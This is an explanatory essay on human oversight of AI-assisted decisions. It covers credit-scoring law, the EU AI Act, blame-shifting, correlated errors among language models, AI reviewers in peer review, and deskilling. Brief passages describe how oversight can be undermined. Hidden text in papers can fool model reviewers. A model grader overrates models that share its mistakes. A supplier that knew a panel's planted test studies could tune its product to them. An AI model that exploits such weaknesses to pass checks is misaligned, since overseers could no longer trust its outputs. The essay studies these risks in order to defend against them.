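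SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. But lenders don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores, so the lender couldn't have explained hers either.

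EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The Court held that calculating the score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was low. The banks formally made the lending decision, but the score largely determined it. If the Court had looked only at who signed the refusal, the woman could have lost her rights to an explanation and to contest the decision.

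The judgment sets no percentage of cases that a lender must decide differently to avoid this result. A low rate of disagreement isn't conclusive, because a careful reviewer would seldom overrule an excellent system. It matters more whether the reviewer could have recognised a bad score and overruled it. Spatola, citing Ruschemeier and Hondrich, notes that people's tendency to trust automated advice can distort decisions that are officially theirs.

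Article 14 of the EU's AI Act tries to make human oversight effective for systems that the law classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design them so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand the system's abilities and limits;
- remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore or reverse that output;
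- stop the system.

Article 26 adds that organisations using these systems must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The postponement became law in July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A system that screens abstracts for a guideline panel probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the panel would have to adopt such safeguards voluntarily.

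### Blame without control, and control without blame

Putting a person in charge of a system can make accountability worse if that person has little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the person.

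One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was escaping. A control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They received much of the early blame, although other people had designed the misleading display.

A panel member could end up in the same position. Suppose the health service buys an AI system and gives her one afternoon to approve a 40-page guideline, without access to the trials. If the guideline turns out to be wrong, the service can point to her signature. She would be formally accountable, even though the people who chose the system and set the timetable had more control over the result.

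Organisations can also avoid questions about their own choices by handing a task to a technology or process and letting it stop others from demanding an explanation when things go wrong. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this "agency laundering" in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). Their examples include algorithms that rate schoolteachers. In Houston, a private firm kept its method for scoring teachers secret, so a teacher with a bad score couldn't find out whether it was correct. The school district had chosen to use the scores, but it could present them as the output of a neutral calculation.

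Elish describes operators who are blamed for things they barely controlled, and an organisation can also launder its agency to escape blame for things it did control. The health service could shift blame from itself to an expert by telling the public that the expert had approved the guideline, while telling the expert that the system had already checked it. Poudyal proposes matching responsibility to control. The developer would then answer for how it described the system, the health service for buying it and for the time it gave reviewers, and the members for judgements they were in a position to make.

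### What makes a signature real

Sometimes nobody takes responsibility for what a signed document claims. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes an American lawyer who let others use his court login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One document still contained the sentence an AI tool had written to introduce its revised text. The magistrate judge found that the lawyer had abandoned a duty he could not delegate.

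A signature can also fail when several people share the work. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which a lawyer drafted part of a document with ChatGPT, knowing that other partners would review it. The lead lawyer didn't think that checking cases was part of his final review. The opposing side found 14 places where the cited cases didn't support the claims. The court fined the firm $50,000, and an individual attorney had to pay another $10,000. Having more reviewers didn't help, because each could assume that checking the cases was someone else's job.

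A signature is real only if the signer could have withheld it for good reason. That takes four things:

- **Time.** ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at an American health insurer spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 refusals that software had prepared. Cigna disputed the account, but nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds.
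- **Information.** The signer needs the evidence behind the claim, or at least the system's record on similar cases. A bank clerk who sees only a credit score has neither.
- **Power to refuse.** If the signer says no, the guideline must not go out until someone has dealt with the objection. Spatola makes a similar point about officials whose right to overrule a system exists only on paper.
- **No penalty for refusing.** A member who sends back a draft shouldn't lose her place on the panel or miss a productivity target because of it.

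These conditions cost money because careful review takes time. If reviewing one guideline takes a panel member 20 hours and she has five hours a week for it, she can sign about one a month. A health service that wants four a month needs more reviewers or has to limit what each signature covers. One member could sign for the extracted data and another for the choice of threshold, provided the guideline states who is accountable for each part.

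Anyone allowed to correct a draft also has to check the corrected version. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk in Louisiana found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

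The panel can test with little effort whether its signatures are reliable. Before a guideline goes out, the chair could pick three of its claims at random and ask the member who signed for each one to explain the evidence without the system's help. The health service could also count how often members refuse to sign. If nobody has refused to sign any of the last 200 drafts, the drafts may all have been good, or members may have felt unable to refuse. Sending them a draft with a serious planted error would help to show which.

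## Functions that depend on many independent people

A signature shows who is accountable for a guideline, but readers also rely on several people having taken part in separate roles, because institutions divide the work of certifying it. Other procedures divide work similarly.

| Procedure | Separate roles | What goes wrong if one party does everything |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Authors submit a paper, reviewers criticise it, an editor decides | Authors approve their own work |
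| Replication | One team reports a result, another repeats the study with new data | A faulty instrument produces the same error twice |
| Appeal | A court decides, and judges who did not hear the case review the decision | Judges rule on their own mistakes |
| Adversarial trial | Two opposing sides look for evidence, a neutral judge or jury decides | Nobody has a reason to look for evidence against the favoured side |

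Many tasks involve a lot of people without being distributed in this sense. *Beyond Tools* (Chen, 2025) describes weather forecasting as something people delegate to a network of scientists, instruments and computer models. If a single machine forecast the weather better than the network, people could use the machine instead, because the next day's weather would show whether it was right. No comparable event shows whether a criminal conviction was right, so people rely on how the court reached it.

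Institutions separate these roles partly because people who work independently make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out, and partly so that no single party holds the power to certify. The second reason would remain even if a court owned the sealed box that is never wrong. There would be no errors to cancel, but whoever operated the box could decide which defendants to test, or quietly replace it with another box, so people would still want somebody else to watch the operator.

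### Five judges

Suppose five judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are right:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0%
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 16.8%

If five independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. With nine such judges, it is right 90% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of independent judges grows, provided each is right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five does worse than a single judge and is right 32% of the time.

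If the five judges always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time, and four of them might as well have stayed at home. For cases in between, there is a handy approximation. If c is the correlation between any two judges' errors (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), then n judges are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the value can never exceed 1/c. A thousand judges with the same correlation would be worth less than 1.7 independent ones.

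The formula comes from averaging numerical estimates. If each judge's error has variance s², the average of n estimates has error variance s²(1 + (n − 1)c)/n, while the average from m independent judges would have error variance s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. It assumes that all judges are equally accurate, that the errors of every pair of judges have the same correlation c, and that all estimates get equal weight.

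For votes it is only a rough guide, because the correlation between pairs of judges doesn't determine how often three or more are wrong at once. Every judge in this table is right 70% of the time, and the correlation is about 0.6 in both middle rows.

| How the five judges' errors are related | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independent | 84% |
| In 60% of cases all five repeat what one source told them, and otherwise they judge independently | 75% |
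| 70% of cases are easy (each judge is right 93% of the time) and 30% are deceptive (each is right 16% of the time) | 71% |
| They always err together | 70% |

On the deceptive cases a vote does harm. A single judge gets 16% of them right, but the majority gets only 3%.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

People who ask several AI systems the same question hope that the systems' errors are independent, as in the top row of that table. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on existing records of multiple-choice answers. In one set, 71 models had answered about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of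 the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A panel that buys the two best systems on the market may therefore get less independence than it expects.

The 60% leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, so it is not the c of the formula. A closer match comes from a test in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues labelled a quarter of the pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human rating as the model's error. These errors correlated at about 0.65, which would make five models equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. The true correlation may be lower, because if the person who labelled a pair misjudged it, every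 model that judged it correctly would appear to have made the same mistake.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best single model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote of 15 models got only 84.3%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This looks like the deceptive cases in the table, where nearly everyone chooses the same wrong answer.

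Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Voting can miss a correct answer that only one model gives, but a person who can recognise it can still pick it out. One model that points to the faulty line is enough to show that a proof contains a mistake, however many others missed it. The importance of a result can't be checked this way, so people who disagree with a lone model have no quick way to find out that it is right.

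### Why agreement alone proves little

Agreement between models needs interpreting, because models can agree simply by all being accurate. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2024) asked eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate the credibility of news outlets. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.81 with each other, but only 0.59 with those of human experts.

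The observed correlations could arise even if the models shared no errors. Suppose each model's rating correlates at 0.9 with an outlet's true credibility, and the models' errors are entirely independent. Two models would then correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, as observed. If the experts' ratings correlated with the truth at 0.66, models and experts would correlate at 0.9 × 0.66 = 0.59, also as observed. In that case, the models would be much more accurate than the experts.

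If the experts are instead always right, the models correlate with the truth at only 0.59, which contributes 0.59², or 0.35, to the correlation between the models. Shared errors must account for the rest, which means the models' errors correlate at about 0.7. The two correlations are consistent with both explanations and with many in between, so choosing an explanation requires other evidence.

Some of that evidence points to shared error. Yang and Menczer found a liberal bias in the default ratings of every model they tested, and Loru and colleagues found that their models most often misjudged reliable outlets on the right. But both teams measured bias against human ratings, so any bias in those ratings would affect both results.

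The guideline panel can avoid the puzzle by testing its screening systems on the 100 known studies it planted among the abstracts. Suppose it runs three systems, and each misses four of these studies. If their errors are independent, there is less than a 1% chance that all three miss the same study. If all three miss the same four, the second and third systems have caught no planted study that the first missed.

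### Has AI narrowed what researchers study?

Shared errors can also affect a whole field. If all of Kitcher's 100 chemists followed the same model's advice on which method to use, their chance of success would be 52%, even if the model correctly identified the better method. They could raise it to 59% by splitting up between the methods.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several controlled experiments that found this kind of convergence in writing. In one, by Doshi and Hauser, people who received story ideas from a model wrote better stories, but the stories resembled each other more. Anderson and colleagues found the same when people used a model to generate ideas, although each person felt more productive.

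It is much less clear whether this has happened in science. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) identified about 311,000 papers that used AI methods among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. It represented each paper as a point in a space, with similar papers close together, and measured how far equal-sized batches of AI and non-AI papers spread out. The AI papers spread out 4.63% less. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations.

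Most of those papers used older machine learning, such as image classifiers, and the results for generative AI are preliminary. Hao and colleagues favour the explanation that AI methods need data, so scientists who use them gather where data are plentiful. This explanation may apply less to a chatbot that helps with any topic. The comparison also can't show that AI moved anyone to a different topic, since scientists in crowded, data-rich areas may have more use for AI.

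*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, November 2026) looked for a change after 2022 and mostly didn't find one. The study analysed 2.5 million full papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025, measuring how much the vocabulary of two randomly chosen papers differed. This diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science, it fell almost steadily throughout the period, which began well before chatbots, as researchers converged on topics such as deep learning.

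The diversity of biomedical papers fell faster after 2022, as feared, but much of the similarity came from standard statements that journals increasingly require about licences, data and who contributed what. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, most of the decline disappeared.

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, used a different measure and found a more discouraging result. They took 300 papers per year in each of eight fields, compared each with 3,000 papers from the preceding five years, and looked for passages that expressed closely related content in different words. Such passages made up 0.43% of the text in 2015–2020 and 1.34% in 2025, when a quarter of papers contained at least one. Pairs of passages that made essentially the same scientific point also became more common. Matching text rose in a second database too, but by less.

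Both studies could be right. Bekkerman and colleagues compared random pairs of papers, which hardly overlap in any year, so a few more near-duplicate passages would barely change their measure. 1.34% of the text is still very little. Papers may increasingly contain similar paragraphs while covering as many topics as before.

The rise that Doron-Arad and Mossel found began in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in late November 2022, which also weakens the case against AI. They consider language models a plausible cause of the later increase but don't claim to have shown it. So far, there is fairly good evidence that models make individual pieces of writing more alike, but only weak evidence that they have narrowed research. Models also don't always converge. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports that agents carrying out empirical studies use diverse methods, though their interpretations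 are vulnerable.

### AI feedback for reviewers

Peer review is the distributed function with the most evidence about AI. Computer science conferences have been short of reviewers for years, and several have tried using language models in different roles.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the most rigorous test, a randomised trial at the large machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. Five cooperating language models read a reviewer's draft and suggested improvements. They could suggest making a vague criticism more specific, point to a passage that already answered the reviewer's question, or flag an unprofessional remark. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs saw the suggestions, and the reviewer could ignore them.

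Reviewers revised 26.6% of the nearly 19,000 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs, although these pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Authors and reviewers also wrote slightly longer replies to each other afterwards.

Any effect on decisions was small. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of papers with none. The difference was not statistically significant, but the smaller group had roughly 3,900 papers, so the result is compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of about three percentage points.

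Thakkar and colleagues protected the reviewers' independence by telling the system to improve the points a reviewer had already made and not to suggest new ones. Reviewers still decided what was wrong with a paper, and the system helped them say it clearly. If the system had proposed criticisms, thousands of reviewers might have adopted the same ones.

### An AI review for every paper

For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave every paper in the full review process, 22,977 in all, one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system finished in under a day and cost less than $1 per paper. It gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

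The organisers then surveyed authors and committee members, who preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on six of nine criteria, most strongly for spotting technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews contained more errors and focused too much on minor issues. Their most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance. The survey was voluntary, so the respondents may not be typical.

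Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 versions of published papers into which a model had inserted an error. It found 76% of the errors concerning correctness but only 45% of those concerning significance. The same kind of model, given a single prompt without the separate stages and tools, found 61% and 26% respectively.

Among committee members who responded, 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% said that it hadn't. These answers are the closest available measure of the effect on decisions. Every paper received an AI review, so acceptance rates couldn't be compared with those of papers without one. Committee members may also have misjudged how much the AI review influenced them, like the people who underestimated ChatGPT's influence on their moral judgements.

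Effects may be larger when reviewers use models without being asked to. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI. It also cites research by Russo Latona and colleagues, who reported that AI-assisted reviews raise papers' scores and acceptance rates and rate borderline papers too highly. These reviewers chose whether to use AI, so some of the difference may come from the kind of reviewer who uses it.

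### What the rules allow

In May 2026 Fichtl and colleagues read the rules for reviewers at 63 conferences on AI and related fields and at 48 leading medical journals.

| Rule on reviewers' use of AI | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Partly allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| The venue itself runs AI reviews | 1 | 1 |

The conferences mostly allow AI help with language. The medical journals put more emphasis on confidentiality, and 15 of the 18 that allow some AI use forbid reviewers from uploading the manuscript.

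ICML, another large machine-learning conference, offered two review policies for 2026, one that banned language models and one that permitted limited use. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* explains that authors could require the ban, and the organisers matched their papers with reviewers who had agreed to it. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers connected with them had used models after agreeing not to.

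ICML's *LLM Policy* also describes how the organisers used randomisation in assigning reviewers to the two policies so that they could compare the outcomes. They may publish the results. ICLR chose a simpler rule for 2026. Anyone who uses a model must disclose that they did and is responsible for its output.

Rules like ICLR's establish who is responsible for a review but do little to keep reviews independent. If three reviewers use the same model, they may make much more similar errors than an editor would expect from three people, even if they each disclose the model, check its output and take full responsibility. For example, if the correlation between reviewers' errors is normally 0.3 and using the same model raises it to 0.6, the three reviews would be about as informative as 1.4 independent reviews instead of 1.9.

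### The case for an AI reviewer

This objection would be stronger if human review were more consistent. NeurIPS has twice had two committees independently review the same submissions, with about 170 papers in 2014 and 882 in 2021. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees in the second disagreed on 23% of the papers. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%.

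The two committees agreed even less about the best work. One selected 29 of the papers for special presentation and the other selected 25, but only three were on both lists. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 review 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, and its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score. The average scores of the two NeurIPS committees had a correlation of 0.59, so GPT-5 predicted the human average about as well as a second human committee would have, though the two correlations come from different conferences and 50 papers is a small sample. GPT-5's mean score was 6.8, far above the human mean of 4.3, but an editor can subtract a constant bias. Two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3, were even more generous, and their scores had almost no relation to the human ones.

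Review committees that often disagree can't be making all the same mistakes, so averaging more opinions would help. But averaging can't remove prejudices that all the reviewers share, such as a dislike of unfashionable methods. An AI reviewer without those prejudices could help more than another person would.

### When it adds independence

Whether it is worth more depends on how its errors correlate with people's. Suppose all reviewers, human or AI, make errors of the same size, people's errors correlate with each other at 0.3, and the editor averages the scores. The table shows how many independent reviewers each group is worth for three possible correlations between the AI system's errors and people's.

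| Reviewers | AI–human correlation 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Three people and an AI system | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Two people and an AI system | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

At a correlation of 0.3, adding the AI system improves the average exactly as much as adding another person. At 0.1 it helps more than another person would, and an editor could improve the average by replacing one of the three people with it. Above about 0.46, adding it makes the average worse than that of the three people alone. An editor who knew the correlation could avoid that loss by giving the system's score little or no weight.

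Nobody knows the real figure, because measuring errors in scores requires knowing how good each paper is. In the AAAI survey, 47% of committee members thought the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% thought it had missed some that a person would have caught. These answers suggest a low correlation, but they are only impressions. Fichtl and colleagues compared the weaknesses that reviewers listed. Once they adjusted for the length of GPT-5's reviews, GPT-5 mentioned about as many of the human reviewers' concerns as another human reviewer did, which would put the correlation nearer the middle column.

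The order of work also matters, because people who read the AI review before forming an opinion adopt its errors, which raises the correlation between their errors and the AI's, whatever it was to begin with. The editor can prevent this by releasing the AI review only after the human reviewers have submitted theirs. The reviewers can then check any technical error it reports. One correct objection can be enough to reject a faulty proof, regardless of how many reviewers raised it.

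An AI reviewer that improves the decision on each paper could still harm a field as a whole. Suppose an unusual paper has a 30% chance of acceptance at any conference, because most reviewers dislike its method. If its authors submit it to three conferences with independent reviewers, the chance that at least one accepts it is 66%. If all three conferences rely heavily on the same model, and that model rates its method poorly, all three may reject the paper for the same reason.

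Kim and colleagues simulated something similar for hiring. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model chosen at random. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, and good recruiters would have rejected them too. But an applicant whom the models misjudged had little to gain from applying elsewhere, and a rejected author would be in the same position.

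Tricks spread in the same way. Hidden text that fools a model will fool it in every paper that contains the text, whereas someone bribing reviewers has to find and persuade them one by one. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) also claims that AI-written reviews are already shifting the criteria reviewers apply to all papers, including those written without AI. If so, authors everywhere would start writing to meet the same criteria.

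### Who holds the power to certify

Suppose a conference found five accurate models whose errors were fully independent and so would cancel out. If one company ran all five, it could still change every verdict with a single update, and it might have submitted papers of its own. The same objection would apply to five human reviewers employed by one company, however honest and able they were.

Using models from five companies would help, but somebody also has to choose the models, write their instructions and decide what happens when they disagree. A conference that left those choices to a model would give it the power that the separate roles exist to divide. The AAAI pilot's system wrote 22,977 reviews, but the pilot was less radical than its size suggests because the system had no vote and committee members could disregard all of its reviews.

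Marchal and colleagues warn that critical review of AI agents by people could become obsolete. This could happen if AI systems wrote most papers and only other AI systems could read them quickly enough to review them. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that these reviewers would miss errors they would make themselves. When one model graded others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the grader's own company.

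The guideline panel would face this problem on a small scale if it drafted the guideline with one company's system and checked it with another of that company's products. It would do better to buy the checking system from a different company and have at least two members read the main trials before seeing either system's output. Neither company should get the list of planted studies, because a supplier that knew them could tune its product to find only those.

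## Losing the skill needed to check

Having two members read the main trials before they see any AI output only helps if they can still judge a trial. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) presents an essay by the law professor Thomas A. Smith, who argues that people can lose such abilities through a series of sound decisions. Smith considers a machine whose advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own, so deferring to it is often rational. His argument depends on roughly these premises:

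- People need skill to check a machine's advice.
- They need practice to acquire that skill and keep it.
- Deferring to the machine takes away the practice.
- Institutions demand reasons only from those who depart from the machine's recommendation.

If all four are true, people who defer whenever it makes sense may end up unable to control the machine.

Suppose a panel member doubts 20 of the 200 numbers that the AI system extracted. In the past, the system has been right in 14 out of 20 such cases. If she has no time to reread the trial reports, she should accept all 20 numbers, especially if the panel wants a written justification for each change. But she would have learned to recognise the six errors by rereading those 20 reports.

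Immanuel Kant blamed people's intellectual immaturity on a lack of courage to think for themselves. Smith says this explanation doesn't fit the present case, because each decision to defer was sound. Urging the member to be braver won't help, so the institution has to change how it organises the work.

### Doctors who worked with AI on some days

The best-known evidence comes from studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. This software recognises images and doesn't generate text, so the studies are only indirect evidence about generative AI.

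*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. With the software on, the share was 25.3%.

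This apparent loss of skill is unlikely to mean that the doctors forgot what an adenoma looks like within three months. They had more than 27 years of experience on average, and they kept practising unaided in nearly half of their later examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had no software to help them.

Other explanations are possible. The centres did almost twice as many examinations in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas, although the result remained after adjustment for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

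A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used the software and in 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they kept none of the gain once they stopped.

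Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors still had the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up, so any loss of attention among them may have worn off. The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a real loss, because its result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

Other results are more encouraging, though also weak. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates didn't fall after the software was introduced, but the doctors may have been improving for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with the software later performed better, but the study included only six doctors. Sánchez (2026) reviews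 the medical evidence in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concludes that it doesn't establish how large or lasting any loss of skill is.

### People who never learn the skill

A beginner who delegates a task may never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers, who had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a software library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

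The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, and weren't significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check code written by AI. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and took just two and a half minutes longer. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who scored higher may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

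Larger experiments on schoolwork have found similar effects. According to *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it.

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults. In the second, participants worked through 11 fraction problems, and only some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants who had been given the AI solved 71% of these, while the others solved 77%. The first experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its exclusion rules may have left more weak participants in the AI group.

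Most of the loss in the second experiment occurred among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had done about equally well on a short test beforehand, but they weren't assigned at random, so another difference between them could explain the result.

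Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions, so the participants had probably missed some practice and become less willing to make an effort. Neither the fractions experiments nor the programming one can show what happens after five years. Studies that seem to show AI improving learning have a different weakness. Many of them test students while the AI is still available, according to a critique by Weidlich and colleagues (2025) that Kuhn and colleagues cite.

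### Accepting an answer without examining it

A person can also have the skill and not use it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people short reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is often wrong. They could consult a chatbot, which hidden instructions randomly set to give right or wrong answers. According to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, participants accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

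Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from deliberately giving a tool a limited job, such as checking spelling. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that surrender also made participants more confident, even when the AI was wrong. A software team in that position would overestimate its understanding of its own code and see no reason to practise.

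PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants rejected 42% of the faulty advice when accuracy was rewarded, up from 20%. So some of them could already find the errors without rewards, but even with rewards, participants accepted most of the faulty advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggests that rewards also don't restore people's willingness to admit ignorance, and found that AI advice reduced it even when the advice was wrong.

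The experiments support Smith's third premise indirectly. If people adopt most answers without working anything out, they get little practice from tasks they are supposed to be checking. However, nobody's skill declined during these sessions, and puzzles in an online experiment are very different from a guideline.

There is less evidence for his premise about who has to give reasons. Spatola reports from his own research that people in highly automated work become worse at detecting errors over time, particularly when the burden of questioning the system outweighs what they expect to gain. A rule that only dissenters must explain themselves creates that kind of burden, though his article doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

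### When every yearly decision is sound

In the earlier cost comparison, delegation was worthwhile only if the check caught at least 42% of the system's errors. That figure was based on people still being right 95% of the time when they did the task unaided. If people get out of practice, both their unaided accuracy and their ability to check the system's work may decline.

The table uses the other numbers from that example: the AI system is right 90% of the time, a check costs 2, a person charges 10 for the task, and an uncaught error costs 1,000. The rates of decline are made up.

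| | Check catches | Unaided person is right | Cost of delegating | Cost of an unaided person | Catch rate needed for delegation to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 95% | 22 | 60 | 42% |
| Year 3 | 60% | 94% | 42 | 70 | 32% |
| Year 6 | 40% | 92% | 62 | 90 | 12% |
| Year 9 | 20% | 90% | 82 | 110 | None |

Delegating costs less than the alternative in every row, so a panel that repeats the comparison each year will always decide to continue. But by year 6 each task costs 62, compared with 60 if the panel had never delegated. The panel can't detect this problem from the break-even point, which falls as people lose skill. By year 9, delegating would cost less than the alternative even if the check caught nothing.

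The panel could avoid this trap by comparing the cost of delegation each year with the cost at the start. It would then see that delegation had become more expensive, but regaining the old skill might take years of practice.

The result changes when the machine is better than the person, which is the case that interests Smith. If the system is right 97% of the time, delegating costs 8 with a check that catches 80% of errors and 26 with one that catches 20%, both far below the cost of 60 without the system. A panel that loses the skill to check is worse off than if it had kept it, but still better off than if it had never used the system.

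The skill is then useful mainly if the system gets worse. Suppose an update lowers the system's accuracy on the panel's trials from 97% to 80%. A panel whose check still catches 80% of errors pays 42 per task until somebody fixes the problem. If the check catches only 20%, the panel pays 162 per task and takes longer to notice the drop. It also can't easily go back to doing the work by hand, because its members are no longer good at it.

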